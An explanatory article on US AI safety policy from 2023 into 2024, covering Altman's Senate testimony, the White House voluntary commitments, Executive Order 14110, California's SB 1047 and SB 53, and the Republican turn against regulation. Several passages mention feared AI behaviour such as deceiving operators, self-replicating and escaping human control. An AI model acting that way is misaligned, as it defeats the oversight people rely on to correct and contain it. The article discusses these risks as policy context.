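# The US political turn against AI safety in 2024 and the debate over a missed window for cooperation

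## What did AI companies and the US government agree on in 2023?

In 2023 the heads of the leading American artificial intelligence companies told Congress and the White House that the government should regulate their most powerful products. By the end of the year, fifteen companies had made public promises about safety, and President Biden had signed an executive order requiring the largest developers to report test results to the government. In 2024, however, several of the companies opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have turned safety promises into legal duties. The Republican Party pledged to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump did so after winning the election. Some people who had worked for AI safety policy now call 2023 and 2024 a missed window for cooperation, while others doubt that there was much of an opportunity. Judging between these views requires knowing what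 the companies and the government had agreed on, which was less than the headlines suggested.

### The parties, the models and the risks

The best-known frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main government actors in 2023 were the Biden White House, the Commerce Department and a group of senators around Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader. Safety advocates press for policy against severe AI risks. They include the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some heads of frontier labs voiced the same fears in public.

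A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, images or code, and it can then draft letters, write programs or answer questions about chemistry. In mid-2023, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Because the term is relative, anyone who writes a rule for frontier models has to decide which models count. In 2023, policymakers tried defining them by comparison with existing models, by the computing power used in training, and by the dangerous things a model can do. The last test is hard to apply because developers cannot tell what a new model can do from its design. They have to test it, often by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm.

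The advocates were concerned about two kinds of severe harm: mass-casualty misuse, such as someone with no training in biology making a weapon with a model's help, and loss of human control, in which an AI system deceives its operators or copies itself out of their reach. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should address both present harms, such as misinformation, and the chance that future systems threaten human existence. Many people who wanted AI regulation in 2023 cared mainly about biased algorithms, lost jobs, stolen songs or fake election advertisements. Supporters of regulation could therefore agree that government should act while differing on which harms it should address.

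### What a policy window is

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In their summary of the book, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe three distinct streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. In the politics stream, elections, party control and the public mood make officials more or less willing to act. A policy window is a limited period in which the three streams come together.

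In Kingdon's account, most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that while a window is open, people must pay close attention to the problem, a workable solution must exist, and policymakers must have the motive and opportunity to choose it. They warn that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so people who want a policy may need to have it ready in advance.

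OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the problem stream. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said in May 2023 that the Senate could not have held a hearing on AI a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The politics stream also looked favourable. Senators of both parties believed that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time, and they did not want to repeat the mistake.

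The policy stream was the weak one because nobody had a finished bill for frontier models that both parties and the companies supported. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, had released a framework for managing AI risks early that year, but companies were free to ignore it.

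### Altman's testimony, 16 May

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. In his opening statement he said only that the government "might consider" a mix of licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability, according to the rush transcript (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He became more definite when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms.

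Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- A set of safety standards would include specific tests that a model has to pass before release. One of his examples was a test of whether a model can replicate itself and escape.
- Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

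Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission before it builds or releases a model. Altman agreed with Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing that permission. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Altman's other answers narrowed the licensing scheme, though. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that it was for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do at the time. He was not sure how long that would take. He told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that small companies, open-source developers and researchers should face lighter rules. He said the easiest way to draw the line was by the amount of computing power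 that goes into a model, but he would prefer a line based on abilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He was vague about legal liability. He agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility for their tools, but when Graham asked whether a person harmed by one could sue OpenAI, he said the question was beyond his expertise.

In May 2023, Altman asked for strict rules on products that neither OpenAI nor anyone else yet sold. A cynic would note that he gave up little by asking. But it was also a sensible way to regulate a technology whose dangers were mostly in the future, and we can't tell from his testimony alone which motive mattered more.

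Altman did not speak for the whole industry either. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified with him, wanted what her company called precision regulation, meaning rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, and not for the technology itself. She told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted more regulation than Altman did, including a safety review before wide release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, and an agency with power to recall products.

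The senators were receptive to the idea of an agency, and the law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters. Kennedy, however, told Marcus that he might not agree with a pre-release review, and Hirono said she could not yet imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology.

The parties understood each other only loosely, as one exchange at the hearing shows. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, read out Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare", and Altman replied about jobs. Altman said that his industry could cause "significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's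 worst fear.

### The extinction statement, 30 May

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. A forum post announcing the *Statement on AI Extinction* also lists Hinton, Bengio and executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories, and notes Meta's absence.

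In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that it had kept the text short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts and public figures see how many others took them seriously. In Kingdon's terms, the statement belonged to the problem stream. Its single sentence proposes no policy, such as an agency, licence or test, and does not mention the United States. A signatory could later oppose any particular bill without contradicting the statement, which limits its value as evidence of a deal.

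### The voluntary commitments, July and September

The first document with specific promises came from the White House. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of leading labs in May, and on 21 July the administration announced that seven companies had accepted a common list of voluntary commitments. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Meta joined these commitments, though it had been absent from the extinction statement.

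The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, four of which bear directly on severe risks. The companies promised to red-team their models, with help from independent experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber dangers and for the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The fourth promise was to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations, as far as they could responsibly disclose them. The other four commitments cover rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, research on bias and privacy, and the use of frontier AI against problems such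 as cancer and climate change.

Three features of the text limited what the companies had given up.

Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 were exempt by name.

In May, Altman had spoken of tests that a model has to pass. The companies promised in July to run tests and report on them, but the text did not oblige them to hold back a model that did badly.

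**No enforcement.** The companies designed their own testing regimes and chose their own experts, and the document provides for no inspector and no penalty.

The White House called the voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies said they intended to keep the promises in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Read literally, this was an agreement that regulation was coming, but it did not commit the companies to supporting any particular regulation. OpenAI was similarly careful in its announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*, where its vice president Anna Makanju presented the commitments as a contribution of concrete practices to a discussion about possible laws. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments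 from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step and added that they had to lead to binding regulation.

On 12 September eight more companies joined. In its notice, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House described the promises as a bridge to government action and said that it was preparing an executive order. The second text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is nearly identical to the first, but it covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced existing model. The change makes sense, because a company well behind OpenAI might otherwise have signed up to rules that never applied to any of its products.

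### The closed Senate forum, 13 September

The next day Schumer held a closed-door forum where senators met technology executives, civil rights and labour advocates, and researchers. His co-hosts were fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 60 of the 100 senators came. According to *Senators, tech CEOs huddle on AI* in The Hill, the panel had 22 people, including Altman, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

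People who remember 2023 as a year of consensus often have this meeting in mind. Schumer says in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that he asked everyone in the room whether regulating AI was partly government's job, and every hand went up. He also argued that promises were not enough, because although many of the companies had accepted the White House commitments, rogue firms would refuse and drag the rest down to their standards.

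Schumer's question was easy to say yes to, since people who wanted labels on election advertisements and people who wanted licences for frontier models could both raise a hand. They did not agree on the particulars. Schumer told reporters that some participants had brought up licensing and testing but that "no consensus emerged yet" (Roll Call, *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*, 2023). In *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) wrote that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation. They reported that Musk wanted a referee, that Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed the licences other companies favoured, and that Zuckerberg raised the question of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Altman's prepared remarks were friendly and general: "We need government to lead, and we look forward to partnering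 with you" (Axios, *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*, 2023).

By then Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed an oversight body that would audit certain AI systems for harms before granting them a licence. This was close to what Altman had asked for in May. Hawley still stayed away from the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and objected that senators were taking advice from monopolists in private. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar complaint from the left. She estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public.

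The Republicans who did take part were not hostile to regulation. Young said that without any rules, the incentives favoured companies that released models quickly. But he also said he had joined the effort partly to make sure that Congress did not act "more boldly or over-broadly" than circumstances required, and Jalonick and O'Brien noted that the split between fear of overregulation and fear of AI often followed party lines. Axios, in *CEOs tell senators* (2023), judged that the forum had strengthened agreement in Washington that the government needed a strong hand, but that immediate action remained unlikely. Congress was busy with a looming budget deadlock. Attention was high but nobody had a solution that enough people would vote for, which is a danger Cairney and Zahariadis describe.

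### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, without waiting for Congress to act. The government published it in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 1 November, which is why sources give both dates. The order is long and covers subjects ranging from civil rights to immigration. Its rules for frontier models take up a few pages.

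The US government defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The definition put the advocates' worries, including loss of control, into an official government document.

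Because nobody can tell in advance whether a model will fit that description, the order also set a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department chose better criteria, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. A separate rule covered large computing clusters, groups of linked machines in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster with that capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold. Altman had told Ossoff that this kind of threshold was the easiest to set.

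Developers of such models had to tell the government about three things on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the work against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose these requirements, and gave NIST 270 days, until late July, to write guidelines for red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

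The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. It let Biden demand information without a new statute, and given the state of Congress at the time, this was probably the only quick route. But Republicans soon objected to the order, and the next president could cancel it. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, as the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* confirm.

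The order was also much milder than what Altman had asked for. Companies had to report on their models and disclose test results, but they did not need permission to build or release a model, and the reporting rules set no minimum test score. Even if a company's report showed that a model was dangerous, those rules gave the government no new power to stop its release.

NIST still needed people who could test frontier models. On 1 November 2023, two days after the order was signed, the administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST for evaluating the most advanced systems. The order's sections on testing and reporting assign the guidelines to NIST without mentioning an institute, and Congress had not created one. The institute could offer to examine a model before release (pre-deployment testing), but it had no legal power to make a company provide one.

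| Status | What it covered | Who stood behind it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Reports on large models, their security, test results and large computing clusters | President Biden, through the Defense Production Act | No licence, no pass mark, and a later president could revoke it |
| Voluntary | Red-teaming, information sharing, protection of weights, public reports | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | Future models only, with no penalty for a broken promise |
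| Voluntary | Testing by the AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department and any company willing to take part | No power to demand a model |
| Only said | A licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits | Altman in May, with several senators in favour of an agency | IBM opposed a new agency, and Congress passed no law |
| Only said | Extinction risk as a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with many researchers | No policy attached |
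| Only said | A role for government in regulating AI | Everyone at the September forum, by Schumer's account | No agreement on what the role should be |

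## Did the companies support regulation when a binding bill came?

OpenAI had lobbied the European Union over binding rules before Altman asked the Senate for them. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that Time obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, a general law on AI with strict duties, such as human oversight, for systems it classed as "high risk". In a white paper of September 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also asked them to drop an amendment that would have applied the high-risk label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave makers of large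 general-purpose models a shorter list of duties.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". That fairly describes parts of it, but the paper is weak evidence that Altman was insincere in the Senate, because OpenAI wrote it eight months before he testified, about a model far less capable than the ones he wanted the government to license. His remarks to reporters in London in May 2023, the month he testified, are more awkward for him. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later withdrew the threat.

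Other companies had never asked for what Altman asked for. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models. It cannot recall the downloaded weights or monitor how people use them, so rules that assume a developer keeps control of its model are much harder on Meta than on OpenAI. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed a joint statement defending open models that Mozilla published in October 2023. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that some executives wanted regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

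### How SB 1047 would have worked

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Wiener told start-up founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act. In hearings he argued for binding rules rather than promises because nobody knew who would run the AI companies in five years, or what pressure for profit they would face.

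After several amendments, the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. The computing threshold matched the one in Biden's 2023 order. The cost floor was new, and it would keep small developers outside the law even after computing became cheap enough for them to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing threshold, but it could adjust the $100 million only for inflation.

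Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for severe dangers, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and follow it.

Before release, the company had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care over safeguards, which is the ordinary standard in negligence law. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

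The bill counted these as critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

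Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The Attorney General could sue for damages or seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Developers faced civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and a later one up to 30 per cent. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million.

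This scheme was milder than the one Altman had described in 2023, since no agency would issue licences and developers would write their own tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of an earlier and stricter draft, rejects the charge that the bill set up a licensing regime. It also says the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". But SB 1047 went further on legal liability than Altman had in his testimony.

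### What the companies wrote

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

Meta made more specific objections in a five-page letter in June 2024 from Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, which the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman objected that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests in the bill, so companies would have to meet standards that nobody had written. He also called the bill's demands on open-source developers unrealistic. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they feared being held responsible for what other people did with them.

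A company can easily keep a promise to test without agreed standards, but a legal duty to test is riskier because a court may decide years later that the tests were not good enough. Meta's complaint about missing benchmarks therefore had some basis, though it looks self-serving because Meta had promised the White House in July 2023 to test for many of the same dangers.

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter on 21 August, after the last big round of amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that frontier models were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise on weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He warned that engineers would leave California. He said states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI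 says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was mostly right, because Kwon objected to state officials enforcing safety protocols but did not name a duty in the bill that would be wrong if Congress imposed it.

Anthropic, by contrast, wrote almost entirely about the bill's provisions. In its letter of 23 July, headed "support if amended", Anthropic (2024) accepted that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It wanted the law to require developers to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but to let them decide what the plan contained. If a defective plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic contrasted developers, who can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, with laptop makers, who cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan one.

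The argument for waiting until harm occurred was that AI safety was too young a science for officials to know which precautions worked. But victims of a mass-casualty attack gain little from a lawsuit, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic's proposal partly addressed these problems by letting the state act early against imminent catastrophic risks.

Wiener accepted many of the requests in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

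| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or dishonest plans and imminent risks | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek injunctions |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator | Abolished, with its main tasks moved to an existing agency under a nine-member board |
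| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Removed |
| Remove the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept at 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees | Contractors still covered, with lighter duties for their employers |

On 21 August, the date of Kwon's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but Amodei added that the company was not certain. He did not ask Newsom to sign. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, says Anthropic came out in support, though the letter was more cautious than that. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought the compromises with Anthropic had somewhat weakened the bill's protections to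 meet objections.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, gave plainer support. He wrote on X in late August that it was a tough call, but California should probably pass the bill. He explained that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, as for any product that might endanger the public. Musk was a rival of OpenAI and was suing it, so his motives were open to question, but a law on frontier developers would have bound xAI as well.

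Some of the opponents' own staff disagreed with them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports a September statement in which employees of leading companies called testing for severe harms "feasible and appropriate". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told The Markup that promises were not enough for him because in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required.

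### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Opposition had grown even as Wiener made concessions, and it included California Democrats in Congress such as Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, whom Kwon cited in his letter.

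Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, he objected mainly that it used a model's size to judge its danger (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

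Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no role for California in the national security side of AI, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

His objection about small models has some merit, since a narrow model trained on biological data could be dangerous at a fraction of the cost. Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold for such models, but SB 1047 did not. However, a bill that covered cheaper models would have burdened the start-ups and open-source developers whom other opponents wanted to protect. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

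### Abstract support or steady objections?

A sceptic can explain the letters by saying that the companies supported regulation only until there was a specific bill. OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation well. Fifteen months after Altman asked for licensing, Kwon opposed a milder scheme. If OpenAI objected only to a state writing the rules, it should have been backing binding federal ones. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which he said would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widen access to research computing, and strengthen AI education. None would oblige OpenAI to do anything, and Kwon did not mention the licensing proposal from Hawley and Blumenthal. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a post by a supporter of SB 1047, makes a similar point about the lack of any stated objection to the bill's contents.

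Trade groups also used the voluntary commitments, which the White House had called a first step towards binding law, to argue against legislation. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), they urged Assembly members to vote no and support a national approach instead, noting that many of the groups' members had signed the commitments.

The sceptic's explanation fits other opponents less well. Meta had been defending open-source models since 2023. The trade groups' preference for federal rules wasn't new either, since the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) had already cited it in March as a reason to oppose the bill. Even Altman, who had asked for a federal agency, had never asked for a Californian one.

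However, a long-held reason is not necessarily the decisive one. Preferring federal regulation places no burden on a company when Congress is not about to pass a law. Amodei agreed with Kwon that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he leaned towards the state bill because he feared that Congress would not act in time. The most likely reason the two companies reached different conclusions is that OpenAI was less concerned about the absence of a law.

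Liability may explain part of the opposition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor of the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. Meta's concern for open-source releases was largely about liability. But Anthropic wanted the bill to rely mainly on liability, and Kwon did not raise it.

On balance, OpenAI looks worst in this comparison. Meta opposed a kind of rule that it had never endorsed. Anthropic negotiated over the bill and became more supportive after getting about half of what it wanted, though it did not clearly endorse it.

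### The regulatory capture argument

Andreessen suspected the large labs of what political economists call regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up cannot. Regulators may also depend on the largest companies for expertise, and lobbyists have few people to persuade when a regulatory board is small.

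*California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* applies the argument to an early version of SB 1047. It mainly criticizes the Frontier Model Division, whose five-person board would have been "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture". The division could charge developers fees and change the threshold for supervising modified models. According to the article, even small teams might then have to hire an auditor to check them against an unclear standard, and companies hostile to open-source software could lobby for rules that hurt it.

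The August amendments addressed much of this. They abolished the division and exempted developers who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model, a threshold no agency could change. The remaining board could not include anyone with a financial interest in a company it regulated. Some risk remained because an agency would still write binding rules for auditors, and large companies would have a strong incentive to influence those rules.

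OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, which is evidence against the broader charge that the leading labs wanted safety rules as a barrier against competitors. Someone who believes the charge can coherently answer that the labs wanted licensing, which keeps newcomers out, and disliked SB 1047 because its costs fell on companies already at the frontier. But if so, people who feared regulatory capture had less reason to fear SB 1047 than the licensing scheme Altman had proposed.

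Open-source developers had a separate complaint that did not depend on anyone's motives, since a rule can damage open-source work by accident. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible AI but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm their community.

### SB 53, the narrower law of 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to propose rules for frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust while supporting innovation.

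SB 53 kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the published safety plan, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from shortly before the final vote, describes a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Developers must explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a standard for how well they must do it.

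SB 53 omitted most of the requirements in SB 1047. It does not ban companies from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or require them to be able to shut a model down. Wiener had included independent audits from 2030 but dropped them to meet objections. The maximum civil penalty fell during the negotiations from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company subject to the heavier duties.

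SB 53 matches several of the requests Anthropic made in July 2024. Companies decide what goes into their plans, they normally have 15 days to report an incident, and the whistleblower rules don't cover contractors. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of imposing the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It still preferred federal rules but said that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

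Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed as a supporter in the committee's summary. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, and another two opposed it outright. OpenAI and Meta made approving statements after Newsom signed the bill.

Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law, which is roughly what it does. In August 2024, Amodei had warned Newsom that if a law only required transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 is somewhat stronger, because a large developer must follow the plan it publishes and can be fined for misleading the public about it. But a developer can still comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

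## How did AI safety become a partisan issue in 2024?

The fight over SB 1047 was largely among Democrats. Wiener wrote the bill, Pelosi opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. Nationally, the two parties moved apart on AI well before the November 2024 election. Little more than a month after Biden signed his AI order, Donald Trump promised to cancel it. By mid-July 2024, the Republican Party had adopted that promise, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors had endorsed Trump, and he had chosen a running mate who distrusted AI regulation.

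### From a rally in Iowa to the party platform

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order* also quotes his claim that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. Trump therefore presented the order as a tool of censorship, although its reporting rules for frontier models dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

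In February 2024 Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". The centre-left think tank Third Way recalled the remark in *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024). Third Way judged that Trump's views on AI were still unformed. If so, he had promised to repeal the main federal policy on AI before settling on his own.

A committee of the Republican National Committee approved the party's platform on 8 July, and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place, the party supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform covers AI only in these two sentences, which appear between cryptocurrency and space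 in a chapter on the economy. The twenty promises at the front do not mention it.

The two sentences did not make clear whether a Republican government would keep testing frontier models. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for safety rules, pointed out in *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) that Trump had not explained "human flourishing" even in a very long convention speech. The phrase was so open to interpretation that the group suggested both the Vatican and the Chicago school of economics as possible sources.

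### Vance's suspicion of the companies

J. D. Vance, then a senator for Ohio and a former venture capitalist, spoke at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024, a few days before Trump picked him as his running mate. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-732*, shows that he accepted some of the worries about AI, including that predators could use convincing chatbots to reach children. But he feared that such worries were being used to justify early regulation that would "entrench the tech incumbents" and keep new companies out.

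Vance said the heads of large technology companies often warned of the terrible dangers of AI and urged Congress to regulate quickly. He worried that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", it would benefit those companies rather than consumers.
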